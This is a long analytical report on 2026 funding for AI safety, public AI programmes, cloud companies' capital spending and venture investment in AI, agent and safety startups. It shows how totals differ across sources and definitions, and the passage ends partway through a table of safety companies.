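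The amount of AI safety funding in the October 2026 Budget package depends heavily on how safety is defined. The trade association techUK breaks down the package in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

| What is counted | Sum | Share of package |
|---|---|---|
| The whole AI package | over £700m | 100% |
| Everything grouped under "AI security" | over £415m | about 59% |
| The AI Security Institute | £120m | about 17% |

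The "AI security" group includes £165 million for biosecurity, much of it for using AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million for using AI to strengthen cyber defences. Both may prevent serious harm, including harm that people cause with AI, but they mostly fund AI as a defensive tool rather than research on making AI itself safe. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The narrow figure could arguably include this money, which would raise it to £160 million, although responding to incidents is closer to policing than to research.

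Counting only grants to outside researchers gives a smaller number still. The institute's first Challenge Fund, which the UK government launched in March 2025, offered £5 million for work on problems such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems. That is about 8% of the institute's budget for 2025/26, though the payments may have run into later years.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, runs a safety programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), the mathematics behind it, and the use of AI in society. DSIT plans to give ARIA £220 million in 2026/27 but gives no breakdown by programme. Because ARIA funds many fields, this figure is only an upper limit on its AI safety spending. Adding all of it to the institute's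 £60 million would more than quadruple the British total.

### The United States

The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mint's column puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. That is a columnist's round number, not a federal budget figure, but CAISI's funding would still be much smaller than the British institute's even if the true figure were twice as high.

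AI Forge could become larger. It funds university research on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control (preventing harm even if a model misbehaves) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attacks). The programme's announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), argues that companies have underexplored many of the AI problems that matter most for national security because the work has no immediate commercial use. It adds that the agency hopes the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The programme therefore covers AI safety subjects, although its purpose is partly military and partly commercial.

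GovSignals, the contractor that runs the programme's website, sets out the funding rules in *About AI Forge*. The first cycle's limit of $1.5 million for a year-long project covers salaries and overheads but not computing, which universities had to estimate separately. DARPA's earlier request for information had allowed for a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more.

DARPA's programme page gives no overall budget for AI Forge. GovSignals expects a new call for proposals about every six months. If DARPA and its partners funded ten projects in each of two rounds a year, all at the first cycle's limit, they would spend $30 million a year plus computing costs. Ten projects per round is an assumption, however, and GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so the 2026 estimate includes no money for AI Forge.

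Other American safety research is spread across agencies and programmes. For example, University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a separate grant for tests that could help guarantee the reliability of language models. To calculate a full American total, someone would have to go through individual awards and decide which ones concern safety.

### Other governments

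It is even harder to tell how much the European Union spends on AI safety. DSIT says the EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, is worth more than £80 billion, but this covers every field of science. Britain alone plans to contribute £2.1 billion to EU programmes in 2026/27, about 35 times its budget for the AI Security Institute. Neither figure can be used to estimate EU spending on AI safety.

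Singapore has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030. A parliamentary question to its Ministry of Digital Development and Information divides the money into fundamental research, applied research and training (MDDI, 2026). Safety work could fall under any of these headings, so this figure too covers AI research in general.

Canada and Australia support safety research partly through Britain's Alignment Project. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI Safety Institute both back it, but the amounts are not public. The $93 million for 2026 includes nothing from Canada, Australia, Singapore or the EU, so it is better read as a minimum for two countries than as a world total.

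### Pooled funds and the same pound

The Alignment Project, the British institute's pooled fund of over £27 million, pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the fund's first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

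The project's backers include AI and cloud companies, two British public bodies (UKRI and ARIA), and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, which both also appear in Manifund's table. Manifund notes that individual contributions are unpublished, but the government has disclosed that OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. There is no public breakdown of how much of the remaining roughly £21 million came from taxpayers, donors and companies.

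Suppose a foundation, a company and a government put £3 million, £5 million and £2 million into a pool, which then gives the whole £10 million to universities. Adding the foundation's grants, the company's donations, the government's spending and the pool's awards gives £20 million, twice the real amount. There are two ways to avoid this:

- Count by payer: record each contribution under whoever first paid it, and record nothing for the pool.
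- Count by recipient: record the pool's £10 million once, and remove the contributions from the three payers' totals.

Counting by payer is better for comparing public and philanthropic money, but it requires knowing each payer's share. For the Alignment Project, the simplest solution is to count the AI Security Institute's whole budget as public money and leave out the project's pooled fund. This avoids double-counting any money the institute puts into the fund. The total then misses contributions from other public bodies, which can't exceed £21 million over the life of the fund.

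Intermediaries make counting errors more likely. OpenAI's contribution, announced as $7.5 million, went to a fund that the British institute created, with the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administering the grant. The same money could appear in a company announcement, a nonprofit's accounts, the fund's total and a university's list of awards. The contribution came from the company and is separate from the OpenAI Foundation's grants.

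The funding a public agency announces can also include private money. The NSF announced that it was investing $10.9 million in research on safe AI through a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. If Coefficient's grant list includes its contribution to the programme, adding that list to the NSF's figure would count the contribution twice.

### Donated computing time

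Nvidia's five-year pledge of computing is worth $50 million a year by the company's own valuation, about 60% of the AI Security Institute's planned budget for 2026/27.

British cloud companies that partner with Nvidia will provide the pledged computing, and Nvidia has not said publicly what this arrangement will cost it. If Nvidia pays them the normal market rate, its cost will be close to $50 million a year. If it gives them discounted chips instead, its cost could be much lower. If that cost were half the stated value, for example, the same computing would count as $25 million a year at Nvidia's cost but $50 million at market price.

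The price of computing may also change over five years. Nvidia states its promise in dollars rather than hours of chip time. If the price of an hour halved, $50 million would buy twice as many hours, as long as Nvidia valued them at the new price. Researchers could judge the gift better if Nvidia also stated the number of hours and the type of chip.

Not all of the work is clearly safety research. Most of the computing is for the wider British AI safety and security community, but some will go to three university groups. One of them, at University College London, is exploring new open-source AI designs. CNA's headline, *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, puts the whole sum under safety. That fairly describes the pledge's stated purpose but may overstate the share that would count under a stricter definition.

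Credits for using AI models are even harder to value. Britain's new AI biosecurity lab has £100 million in cash from the government and a promise from OpenAI and Anthropic of "up to £200 million" in credits for their products, at prices the companies set. The Treasury correctly describes these as model credits, but LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports the lab as having £200 million from the two companies and £100 million from the government, which could easily lead readers to think it has £300 million to spend.

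The best practice is to list donated computing and credits beside cash without adding them to the cash total. AI Forge already does this by asking universities to keep computing costs out of a project's main budget.

### Public money for reasoning and augmentation tools

The British Treasury's October 2026 package contains no item for reasoning tools, and neither do AI Forge's three research areas. The nearest items in the Treasury package are £15 million for a prize for AI that solves common problems, starting with health, and £30 million for local partnerships whose work will include teaching workers AI skills. Both might fund an augmentation tool but aren't required to.

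Governments build some of these tools for their own use. DSIT reports that departments are now using two products it developed in-house, Consult and Redbox. Consult helps officials find the main themes in responses to public consultations, which makes it a reasoning tool by most definitions. Its cost probably appears in the accounts under staff and computing rather than under a separate programme budget.

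Some safety programmes also include research on augmentation. Jakob Foerster, who directs the Oxford-led group that will receive some of Nvidia's computing, says the group will use the gift to explore "human-AI co-improvement". Nvidia has not said how much computing the group will get. There is therefore no identifiable public budget for reasoning tools, although governments are clearly spending something on them.

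## Company accounts: what the cloud companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta report their capital spending every quarter, so data on it are far more complete than data on grants or public budgets. They spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua, a finance site summarising a *Financial Times* report. Press reports usually put their 2025 total at about $410 billion, so the companies' October forecasts of $720–740 billion for 2026 imply growth of 76–80%.

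Amazon has the largest budget and still expects to spend $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Associated Press). The last column of the table shows how much each company would have to spend between October and December to meet its forecast. All sums in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | Left for the fourth quarter |
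|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | about 220 | 44 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 | 63–73 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 170 | 52 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 | 49–59 |
| **Total** | **207** | **720–740** | **208–228** |

The combined forecast looks more reliable than the individual ones. To meet their forecasts, Meta would have to spend at least 41% more in the fourth quarter than in the third, and Alphabet at least 23% more. Amazon's forecast leaves only $44 billion for the fourth quarter, 42% less than it spent in the third. Either Amazon expects its purchases to drop sharply or it will overshoot, which could make up for a shortfall elsewhere.

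None of the four has published a figure for 2027. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said capital spending would "increase significantly", according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald, a commentator, extrapolates that the four will probably reach a combined $1 trillion, an increase of at least 35%. SpaceX, which some counts include, plans to raise its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

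### Why published totals differ

Published totals for the cloud companies' spending in the first nine months of 2026 include $497 billion and over $515 billion. The lower total counts the cash the companies paid for property and equipment. Fitzgerald's higher total also includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases because they cover most of the asset's useful life.

| Company, January–September 2026 | Cash paid ($bn) | Broader measure ($bn) | Difference ($bn) |
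|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 175.7 | about 179 | about 3.5 |
| Alphabet | 132.0 | 132.0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 106 | 118.1 | 12 |
| Meta | 83.1 | 85.8 | 2.7 |
| **Total** | **497** | **over 515** | **over 18** |

The broader figure for Amazon is Fitzgerald's total minus the figures for the other three companies. Microsoft's figure comes from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

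Finance leases probably explain the differences for Amazon and Meta, which total about $6 billion. Meta includes principal payments on finance leases in capital expenditure, as Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) notes. Fitzgerald puts Amazon's third-quarter capital expenditure at $78.7 billion including finance leases, $2.9 billion more than the *Financial Times* report does.

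Microsoft accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, and leases are only part of the reason. Its cash payments for property and equipment recently grew faster than its broader measure of capital spending. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Microsoft said this was because it receives equipment and pays for it at different times, and because finance leases made up a smaller share of its spending. The broader measure therefore includes some equipment that Microsoft has received but not yet paid for. It isn't clear how much of the $12 billion comes from leases and how much from timing.

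The 2026 forecasts also mix definitions. Amazon forecasts cash spending, Meta includes lease repayments and Microsoft includes leased assets. Putting all four companies on one basis would probably move the total by only a few per cent, since the whole gap for the first nine months is under 4%. The choice of definition matters more for a single company's cash flow. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026) warns against comparing Meta's free cash flow (operating cash left after capital spending) with measures that leave out lease repayments.

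Some totals cover a different set of companies. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) puts spending at $230.4 billion in the latest quarter, including the software and cloud company Oracle, whose quarter ended in August, a month before the others'. Microsoft's financial year also starts in July, so its *FY27 Q1* covers July to September 2026. Adding Microsoft's financial year 2026 to the other companies' calendar year 2026 would therefore include Microsoft spending from the second half of 2025.

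All of these totals omit some construction. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its partners are paying the other 80%, about $33 billion, which does not appear in Meta's capital spending during construction. Fitzgerald is unsure whether Meta's 20% will appear there.

Renting computing power also complicates the count. According to S&P Global (2026), Alphabet told investors in July that it was adding costlier capacity from outside cloud providers because it was short of its own. Ordinary rent of this kind is a running cost, not capital spending. Microsoft, however, blamed late deliveries of outside capacity for its low capital spending in the third quarter, which suggests it counts at least some of that capacity as capital spending, presumably through finance leases.

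### What the money buys

Most of the money goes on computing equipment. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports from Microsoft's earnings call that about three-quarters of the company's third-quarter capital spending was for short-lived assets, mainly processors. The share had been about half a year before, in the same quarter, and about two-thirds in the three quarters since. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the spending included higher memory and storage costs, so part of its growth reflects higher prices rather than more computing power.

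Alphabet divided its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into 65% for servers and networking equipment and 35% for data centres. In July, S&P Global reported 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking. Networking equipment is grouped with servers in the first split and with data centres in the second, so the mix may not have changed.

The cost of a data centre also includes power equipment and cooling, which the companies' headline splits don't show separately. Alphabet has signed multi-year energy contracts, which will add to its running costs but not its capital expenditure.

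Amazon's budget is the least specific to AI. D'Innocenzio reports that it also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. Fitzgerald puts Amazon's third-quarter spending at $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion, or 65%, went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. If the same share held all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion budget would go to other parts of the business, more than half of what Meta plans to spend in total.

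### Who uses the machines

The four companies use their data centres for their own products and, except for Meta, rent much of the capacity to cloud customers. In the third quarter AWS brought in $46.0 billion of revenue, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion. These figures show that outside demand is large, but not how much of the capital spending serves it, because cloud revenue also pays for staff, electricity and software, and comes partly from equipment bought in earlier years.

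Google Cloud's revenue also includes sales of the AI chips Alphabet designs. The chips it makes for sale are inventory, not long-lived assets, so its capital expenditure does not include them. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026) reports that Alphabet's investment in this inventory reduced its operating cash flow during the quarter.

Some of the cloud companies' customers are also their competitors. Amazon (2026) lists Meta and OpenAI among the companies that signed new AWS agreements. Anthropic, one of Google's largest cloud customers, has committed to using up to a million of Google's AI chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). Some of Alphabet's capital spending therefore goes toward capacity that Anthropic pays for with its revenue and investors' money.

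AI models need computing power both for training and for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. Google's models now process nearly 32 billion tokens (units of text) a minute for outside developers and businesses that reach them through software connections, more than four times the level of a year ago. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, token volume grew nearly 17-fold in a year. Neither figure gives a dollar cost, because the cost of a token varies greatly between models and usually falls over time. Meta, for example, expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

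The companies publish no comparable figures for training. The same processors can often both train and run AI models, so a company may not know when it buys a server how much time the server will spend on each.

### What the companies do not disclose

None of the four companies says what share of its capital spending goes to AI. Amazon comes closest. Its purchases of property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion in the year to September 2026, an increase it says "primarily reflects" AI.

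That wording allows only a weak estimate of AI's share. Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion over those twelve months and its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, so its capital spending was about $211 billion. If "primarily" means more than half, at least $47 billion of the increase was for AI, or 22% of the total. The real share is almost certainly much higher, because Amazon was already spending heavily on AI the year before, but the statement is consistent with either 40% or 80%.

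Even counting only AWS would overstate Amazon's AI spending, because AWS also runs ordinary websites, databases and business software. Treating the full $720–740 billion as AI spending therefore overstates the total by an unknown amount, probably more for Amazon than for the other companies.

Spending on frontier research, the development of the most advanced models, is even harder to isolate. The companies don't separate the machines their researchers use from those that serve customers. Researchers' salaries are running costs, so capital spending excludes a large part of the research budget.

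There is no figure for agents either. Microsoft now reports a segment called "Agents and Infra", which had revenue of $76.8 billion in the third quarter, but the segment includes all of Azure, Microsoft 365 cloud subscriptions, server licences and support services. That revenue covers most of Microsoft's business, and doesn't show what customers pay for agents or what Microsoft spends on them.

### Turning a year's spending into a yearly cost

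Depreciation, the yearly charge for long-lived assets, depends on how long a company expects to use them. Alphabet, for example, states that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years and its data centres seven to 40.

Suppose Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, the middle of its forecast, and divides all of it in the proportions it reported for the third quarter.

| Asset | Spending | Useful life | Charge for each full year |
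|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $130bn | 6 years | $21.7bn |
| Data centres | $70bn | 7 to 40 years | $1.8–10.0bn |
| **Total** | **$200bn** | | **$23.4–31.7bn** |

Yearly depreciation is 12–16% of the headline spending figure. If all four companies had Alphabet's mix of assets and asset lives, $730 billion of spending would become a charge of about $85–115 billion a year. Microsoft's charge is probably somewhat higher than this estimate implies, because it puts a larger share of its money into short-lived equipment.

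The yearly cost depends mostly on how long the servers last. If better chips made Alphabet's servers obsolete after three years, it would rise to $45–53 billion, or 23–27% of the headline figure.

The example also covers only one year's purchases, while a company's accounts include charges for everything it bought earlier and still uses. If Alphabet spent $200 billion every year, by the sixth year its accounts would include $130 billion a year in charges for servers alone. If the companies' spending stopped growing but didn't fall, the gap between spending and yearly cost would therefore narrow over several years.

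### How the companies pay

Until recently the four companies could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses produced. In the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft could, with free cash flow of $18.6 billion. Amazon's was minus $33.5 billion, Alphabet's minus $9.1 billion and Meta's minus $2.1 billion, so the four together spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. It was Meta's first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2012, according to Finance.ua.

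A single quarter's figures can be misleading. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects and its operations produced $42.3 billion of cash, but without a $5.2 billion European fine the shortfall would have been only $3.9 billion. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies still had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier.

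The companies are raising money from investors to cover the difference. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares during the third quarter. Its long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $125.1 billion nine months later, though it still had $265.1 billion in cash and securities. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and that Meta plans to issue $95 billion with backing from Nvidia and two other chip makers. Meta will also create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment.

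Alphabet and Meta have also stopped buying back their own shares. They spent over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026.

### Whether spending will be cut

Investors have become much more doubtful. According to Finance.ua, the four companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their October reports, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020.

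These answers are weaker evidence of a fall in the total than they might seem, because one company could announce a cut while the other three kept growing. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction in October was under 1% of the combined total. If all four companies instead spent 20% less than planned, every funding ratio that uses their spending would also fall by 20%, even if safety funders gave the same amount.

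Customers were more confident than investors, at least in the summer. Between May and July, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies. None planned to cut their AI budgets, and 73% expected to raise them. But the survey came before the autumn fall in share prices and measured plans rather than contracts.

Contracts would make a sudden stop in spending difficult. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. The total is more than five times its planned capital spending for 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that these obligations run past 2031. They also cover energy and inventory, so not all of the total is future capital expenditure. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted business that it has still to deliver.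 It would struggle to serve those customers if it stopped building, although the contracts depend on the customers' ability to pay.

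## Deal databases: AI companies, agents and mission-driven startups

Some of the cloud companies' largest customers pay for computing with venture capital. Private companies raised about $700 billion from venture investors in the first nine months of 2026. AI companies raised about $496 billion of that, including $227 billion raised by OpenAI and Anthropic.

The databases that supply these totals are much less useful for agents and mission-driven companies, because the amounts depend almost entirely on which companies one includes. Companies that mainly sell agents raised at least $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Mission-driven companies raised between $0.15 billion and over $200 billion that year, depending on whether one includes the large laboratories.

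### How a database records a round

A round is one sale of shares by a private company to a group of investors. Seed rounds usually pay for a first product, and later rounds (Series A, Series B and so on) pay for growth. Unlike listed companies, private companies don't have to publish accounts, so PitchBook, CB Insights, Crunchbase and Preqin compile their databases from press releases, news reports, regulatory filings and what founders and investors tell them.

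Many entries in deal databases don't include the size of the deal. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that CB Insights recorded about 23,500 deals worth $698.3 billion between January and September 2026, or about $30 million a deal. Yet CB Insights gives the average as $49.8 million. Both figures can be right if CB Insights knows the size of only about 14,000 of the deals. The other 9,500 are probably mostly small, so the dollar total probably leaves out a smaller share of the money than of the deals.

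Totals also change after publication. In April, *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), a report by the accounting firm KPMG based on PitchBook's data, put global venture investment in the first quarter at $330.9 billion. In July, KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) raised that figure to $332.9 billion. Some revisions are larger and downward. KPMG's second-quarter total for Asia fell from $50.8 billion in the July report to $44.6 billion in the next one, according to UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源*, a Taiwanese news article.

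Deal databases normally credit the whole round to every kind of investor who took part. KPMG's chart of corporate investors shows $274.6 billion for the first quarter of 2026, or 82% of all venture investment. KPMG notes that this is the full value of the rounds that corporate investors joined, not the amount they put in. The chart therefore can't show how much of the money came from cloud companies that will get some of it back when AI laboratories pay them for computing.

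Venture totals exclude acquisitions and sales of shares on the stock market. They therefore omit the $250 billion SpaceX paid for the AI laboratory xAI early in 2026 and the $75 billion SpaceX raised by listing its own shares in June. xAI's spending now appears in SpaceX's accounts, and deal databases will show one fewer large laboratory.

Deal databases use tags to identify AI companies. In *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD starts with Preqin's industry categories, then runs an automated keyword search on each company's description of its activities. If a company passes, all investment in it counts as AI investment, whether AI is its whole product or one feature.

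The number of AI deals depends heavily on how broadly the AI tag is applied. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* covers 215 deals in new technologies, of which 52 were AI deals. Including another 72 companies that applied AI in some other field brings the number to 124. Companies' own descriptions are also a weak guide. SVB's *State of the Markets* (2026), from the bank that lends to many American startups, estimates that two in five "AI" companies exaggerate their use of AI. Their share of dollars is probably much smaller, because the largest rounds go to companies that plainly do build AI.

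### All venture investment in 2026

The three best-known totals for the first nine months of 2026 differ by about 7%. The Crunchbase figures below come from National Law Review, and the KPMG figures come from newmoney's *KPMG*, a Greek summary of KPMG's third-quarter report. The last column shows each total minus $227 billion, the combined CB Insights figure for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Database | January–September ($bn) | Third quarter ($bn) | Third-quarter count | January–September without OpenAI and Anthropic ($bn) |
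|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | 679 | 159 | about 6,000 startups | 452 |
| CB Insights | 698 | 187 | about 6,900 deals | 471 |
| KPMG, from PitchBook | 728 | 171 | 8,341 deals | 501 |

This agreement is partly luck, because the quarterly gaps go in opposite directions. KPMG's first-quarter total was about $45 billion higher than the $286 billion in CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1’26* (2026), but CB Insights' third-quarter total was $16 billion higher than KPMG's, even though CB Insights counted about 1,400 fewer deals.

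A few large rounds could explain most of the third-quarter gap. CB Insights lists $10 billion for OpenAI and $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence, an AI lab that Ilya Sutskever co-founded. KPMG's two largest rounds are $5 billion for the data company Databricks and $3.9 billion for Crusoe, which builds data centres, so KPMG can't have counted the OpenAI or Safe Superintelligence rounds at those sizes in that quarter. Crunchbase includes Safe Superintelligence but apparently not OpenAI's $10 billion. The databases may have assigned the money to different quarters, or KPMG and Crunchbase may add it later. CB Insights also counts $2.2 billion for Liverpool FC, a football club that few people would consider a startup.

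Limiting the total to certain stages changes it far more than switching databases. Dominguez's newsletter *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026) puts American venture investment at $515.8 billion for the nine months. The investment firm DataTribe, also using PitchBook's data, counted only rounds from seed to Series E and got $187.25 billion, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of the American money went to rounds outside that range, mostly very late ones. The smaller figure is the better guide to what a young company can raise.

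### The AI share, with and without the two largest laboratories

CB Insights puts AI investment at $495.5 billion for the nine months, in about 8,200 deals.

| January–September 2026, CB Insights | $bn | Share of all venture investment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 132.0 | 19% |
| Anthropic | 95.0 | 14% |
| All other AI companies | 268.5 | 38% |
| Companies outside AI | 202.8 | 29% |
| **Total** | **698.3** | **100%** |

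OpenAI and Anthropic account for 46% of AI investment. Most of that money also appears in KPMG's list of large deals, which shows that OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in the first quarter and Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in the second.

Investment in AI companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic grew as well. CB Insights says total AI investment was 2.8 times as high as in the same months of 2025, which implies about $177 billion for that period. The other companies raised about 50% more in 2026 than the whole field, including those two, had raised a year before.

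Eight large rounds account for about $45 billion of the remaining $268.5 billion, so that figure does not represent funding for small startups alone. In the second quarter, Project Prometheus, an AI company backed by Jeff Bezos, raised $12 billion, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion and the defence company Anduril raised $5 billion. The other five were the largest third-quarter rounds after OpenAI's, raised by Databricks, Safe Superintelligence, Crusoe, Mistral and Moonshot AI. The number of AI deals fell by 21% over the year, while the amount invested nearly tripled.

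The databases' third-quarter figures are closer for AI than for venture investment as a whole. CB Insights counts $103.3 billion of AI investment and Crunchbase counts $102 billion, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Because their venture totals differ, AI's share is 55% in CB Insights' data and 64% in Crunchbase's. CB Insights' AI figure includes OpenAI's $10 billion and Crunchbase's apparently does not, so Crunchbase must be labelling more of the other companies as AI.

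Most of the money goes to American companies. AI companies took $355.9 billion, or 86%, of the $412.7 billion that American startups raised in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). The share was 82.7%, or about $427 billion, after nine months, according to Dominguez's figures.

### The OECD's figures for 2025

The OECD provides the closest thing to an official count. It puts venture investment in AI firms at $258.7 billion in 2025, 61% of the world total of $427.1 billion. Its data come from Preqin, so the count has the same weaknesses as other commercial databases, but the OECD publishes its method and has nothing to sell to investors.

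| 2025 | OECD ($bn) | Other source ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| All venture investment, world | 427.1 | 508 (KPMG) |
| AI companies, world | 258.7 | over 200 (CB Insights) |
| AI companies, United States | 194 | 209 (NVCA) |

KPMG's figure is the sum of its four quarters. The third line is calculated from the $320 billion total and 65.4% AI share in NVCA (2026), published by the American venture industry's association. KPMG's world total is 19% above the OECD's, while CB Insights gives only a round minimum for AI. The two AI estimates for the United States differ by 8%. It therefore seems reasonable to allow for an error of 10–20% in either direction in any annual total of this kind, which is far too small to affect a comparison with grants.

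The OECD's figures for smaller categories warrant more caution. The OECD counts only $35.3 billion for "generative AI", the systems that produce text, images or code. The five largest AI deals of the year totaled nearly $63 billion, so at least $27 billion of that must fall outside the category. The category probably excludes some of the very large sums that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2025.

Another $109.3 billion, or 42% of the AI total, went to firms in "IT infrastructure and hosting". Some of these firms, such as Crusoe, build data centres and rent them out. Their investors' money buys chips and buildings, as does the capital spending of cloud companies such as Microsoft, but the investments appear in deal databases and the capital spending appears in company accounts.

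### How much goes to agents

Estimates of investment in AI agents range from a few billion dollars to a few hundred billion. PitchBook's estimate for the first half of 2025, reported by Axios, was almost $2 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2024. New Market Pitch, which sells market reports, counted $4.7 billion for the year to June 2026 in its *Agentic AI Startup Funding 2025-2026*.

New Market Pitch counts a company as an agent company only if more than 80% of its activity is software that plans and completes multi-step tasks. It leaves out copilots, which make suggestions while a person does the work, and larger AI companies that offer agents as one feature. It also leaves out funding rounds below $300,000 and rounds of undisclosed size.

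| Who counts as an agent company | Period | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Startups that PitchBook classes as AI agent companies | January–June 2025 | almost $2bn |
| Companies that do little but agents (New Market Pitch) | July 2025–June 2026 | $4.7bn |
| The same, 2026 rounds only | January–June 2026 | $3.2bn |
| The same, plus OpenAI and Anthropic | January–June 2026 | about $220bn |

The third line adds up the 31 rounds that New Market Pitch dates to 2026. The fourth adds the $122 billion that OpenAI had raised by June and Anthropic's $95 billion. Anthropic does not appear among the largest rounds of the third quarter, so it must have raised almost all of its $95 billion by June.

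There is a serious argument for the largest figure, because many agents run on models that OpenAI and Anthropic built, and both companies also sell agents. If a tenth of what the two raised were for agents, that would be about $22 billion, nearly seven times what the specialised companies raised. The tenth is only an illustration, since neither company divides its spending this way and the same models also answer questions for people who stay in charge throughout.

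Even smaller companies that make coding tools are hard to classify as agent or augmentation companies. Anysphere's Cursor, a program for writing code with AI's help, began as an augmentation tool but can now do long tasks by itself. The OECD notes that Anysphere raised $900 million in 2025, nearly half as much as PitchBook's total for agent startups in the first six months of that year. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* later reported an announced $60 billion purchase of Cursor. That is almost 20 times what the agent companies on New Market Pitch's list raised in the first half of 2026, but a purchase mainly pays a company's existing owners, so it doesn't belong in a total for new investment.

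The $3.2 billion is the most defensible figure for 2026, as a minimum. Anyone can check it because New Market Pitch names every round. KPMG separately reports the largest one, $1 billion for Cognition, which makes the software-engineering agent Devin. The list certainly misses some money. It contains no company from Asia-Pacific or Latin America, which New Market Pitch thinks may be partly because the list relies on announcements in English.

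The list also errs in the other direction by including companies that sell security or data access to the makers of agents, and a few whose products keep people involved. New Market Pitch describes one of these, Dust, as a platform for collaboration between people and agents. Another, Actively, makes sales agents for "replacing or augmenting" human work. If funding were classified by who stays in charge, part of these companies' funding would count as funding for augmentation.

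The apparent growth depends largely on two companies. Agent companies on the list raised $1.5 billion in the second half of 2025 and $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Of the later figure, $1.95 billion came from two rounds in May, Cognition's and a $950 million round for Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. Without Cognition and both of Sierra's rounds, the total rose only from $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion.

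No comparable count exists for augmentation tools. AI investment outside the agent list can't all be counted as money for augmentation, because it includes data centres, chips, weapons and the large laboratories. The copilots that New Market Pitch excluded would be a better starting point, but it gives no total for them.

### Companies that sell safety, and companies with a mission

The databases record products, so a count of safety companies is only a rough substitute for a count of mission-driven ones. It can include companies that sell safety products without having a mission and miss mission-driven companies that sell something else.

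New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts $369 million of investment in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million from January to May 2026. The 2026 figure covers nine rounds, which show how broad its definition of AI safety is.

| Company | Raised, January–May 2026 | Type of product |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $150m | Tools for understanding and changing how models work |
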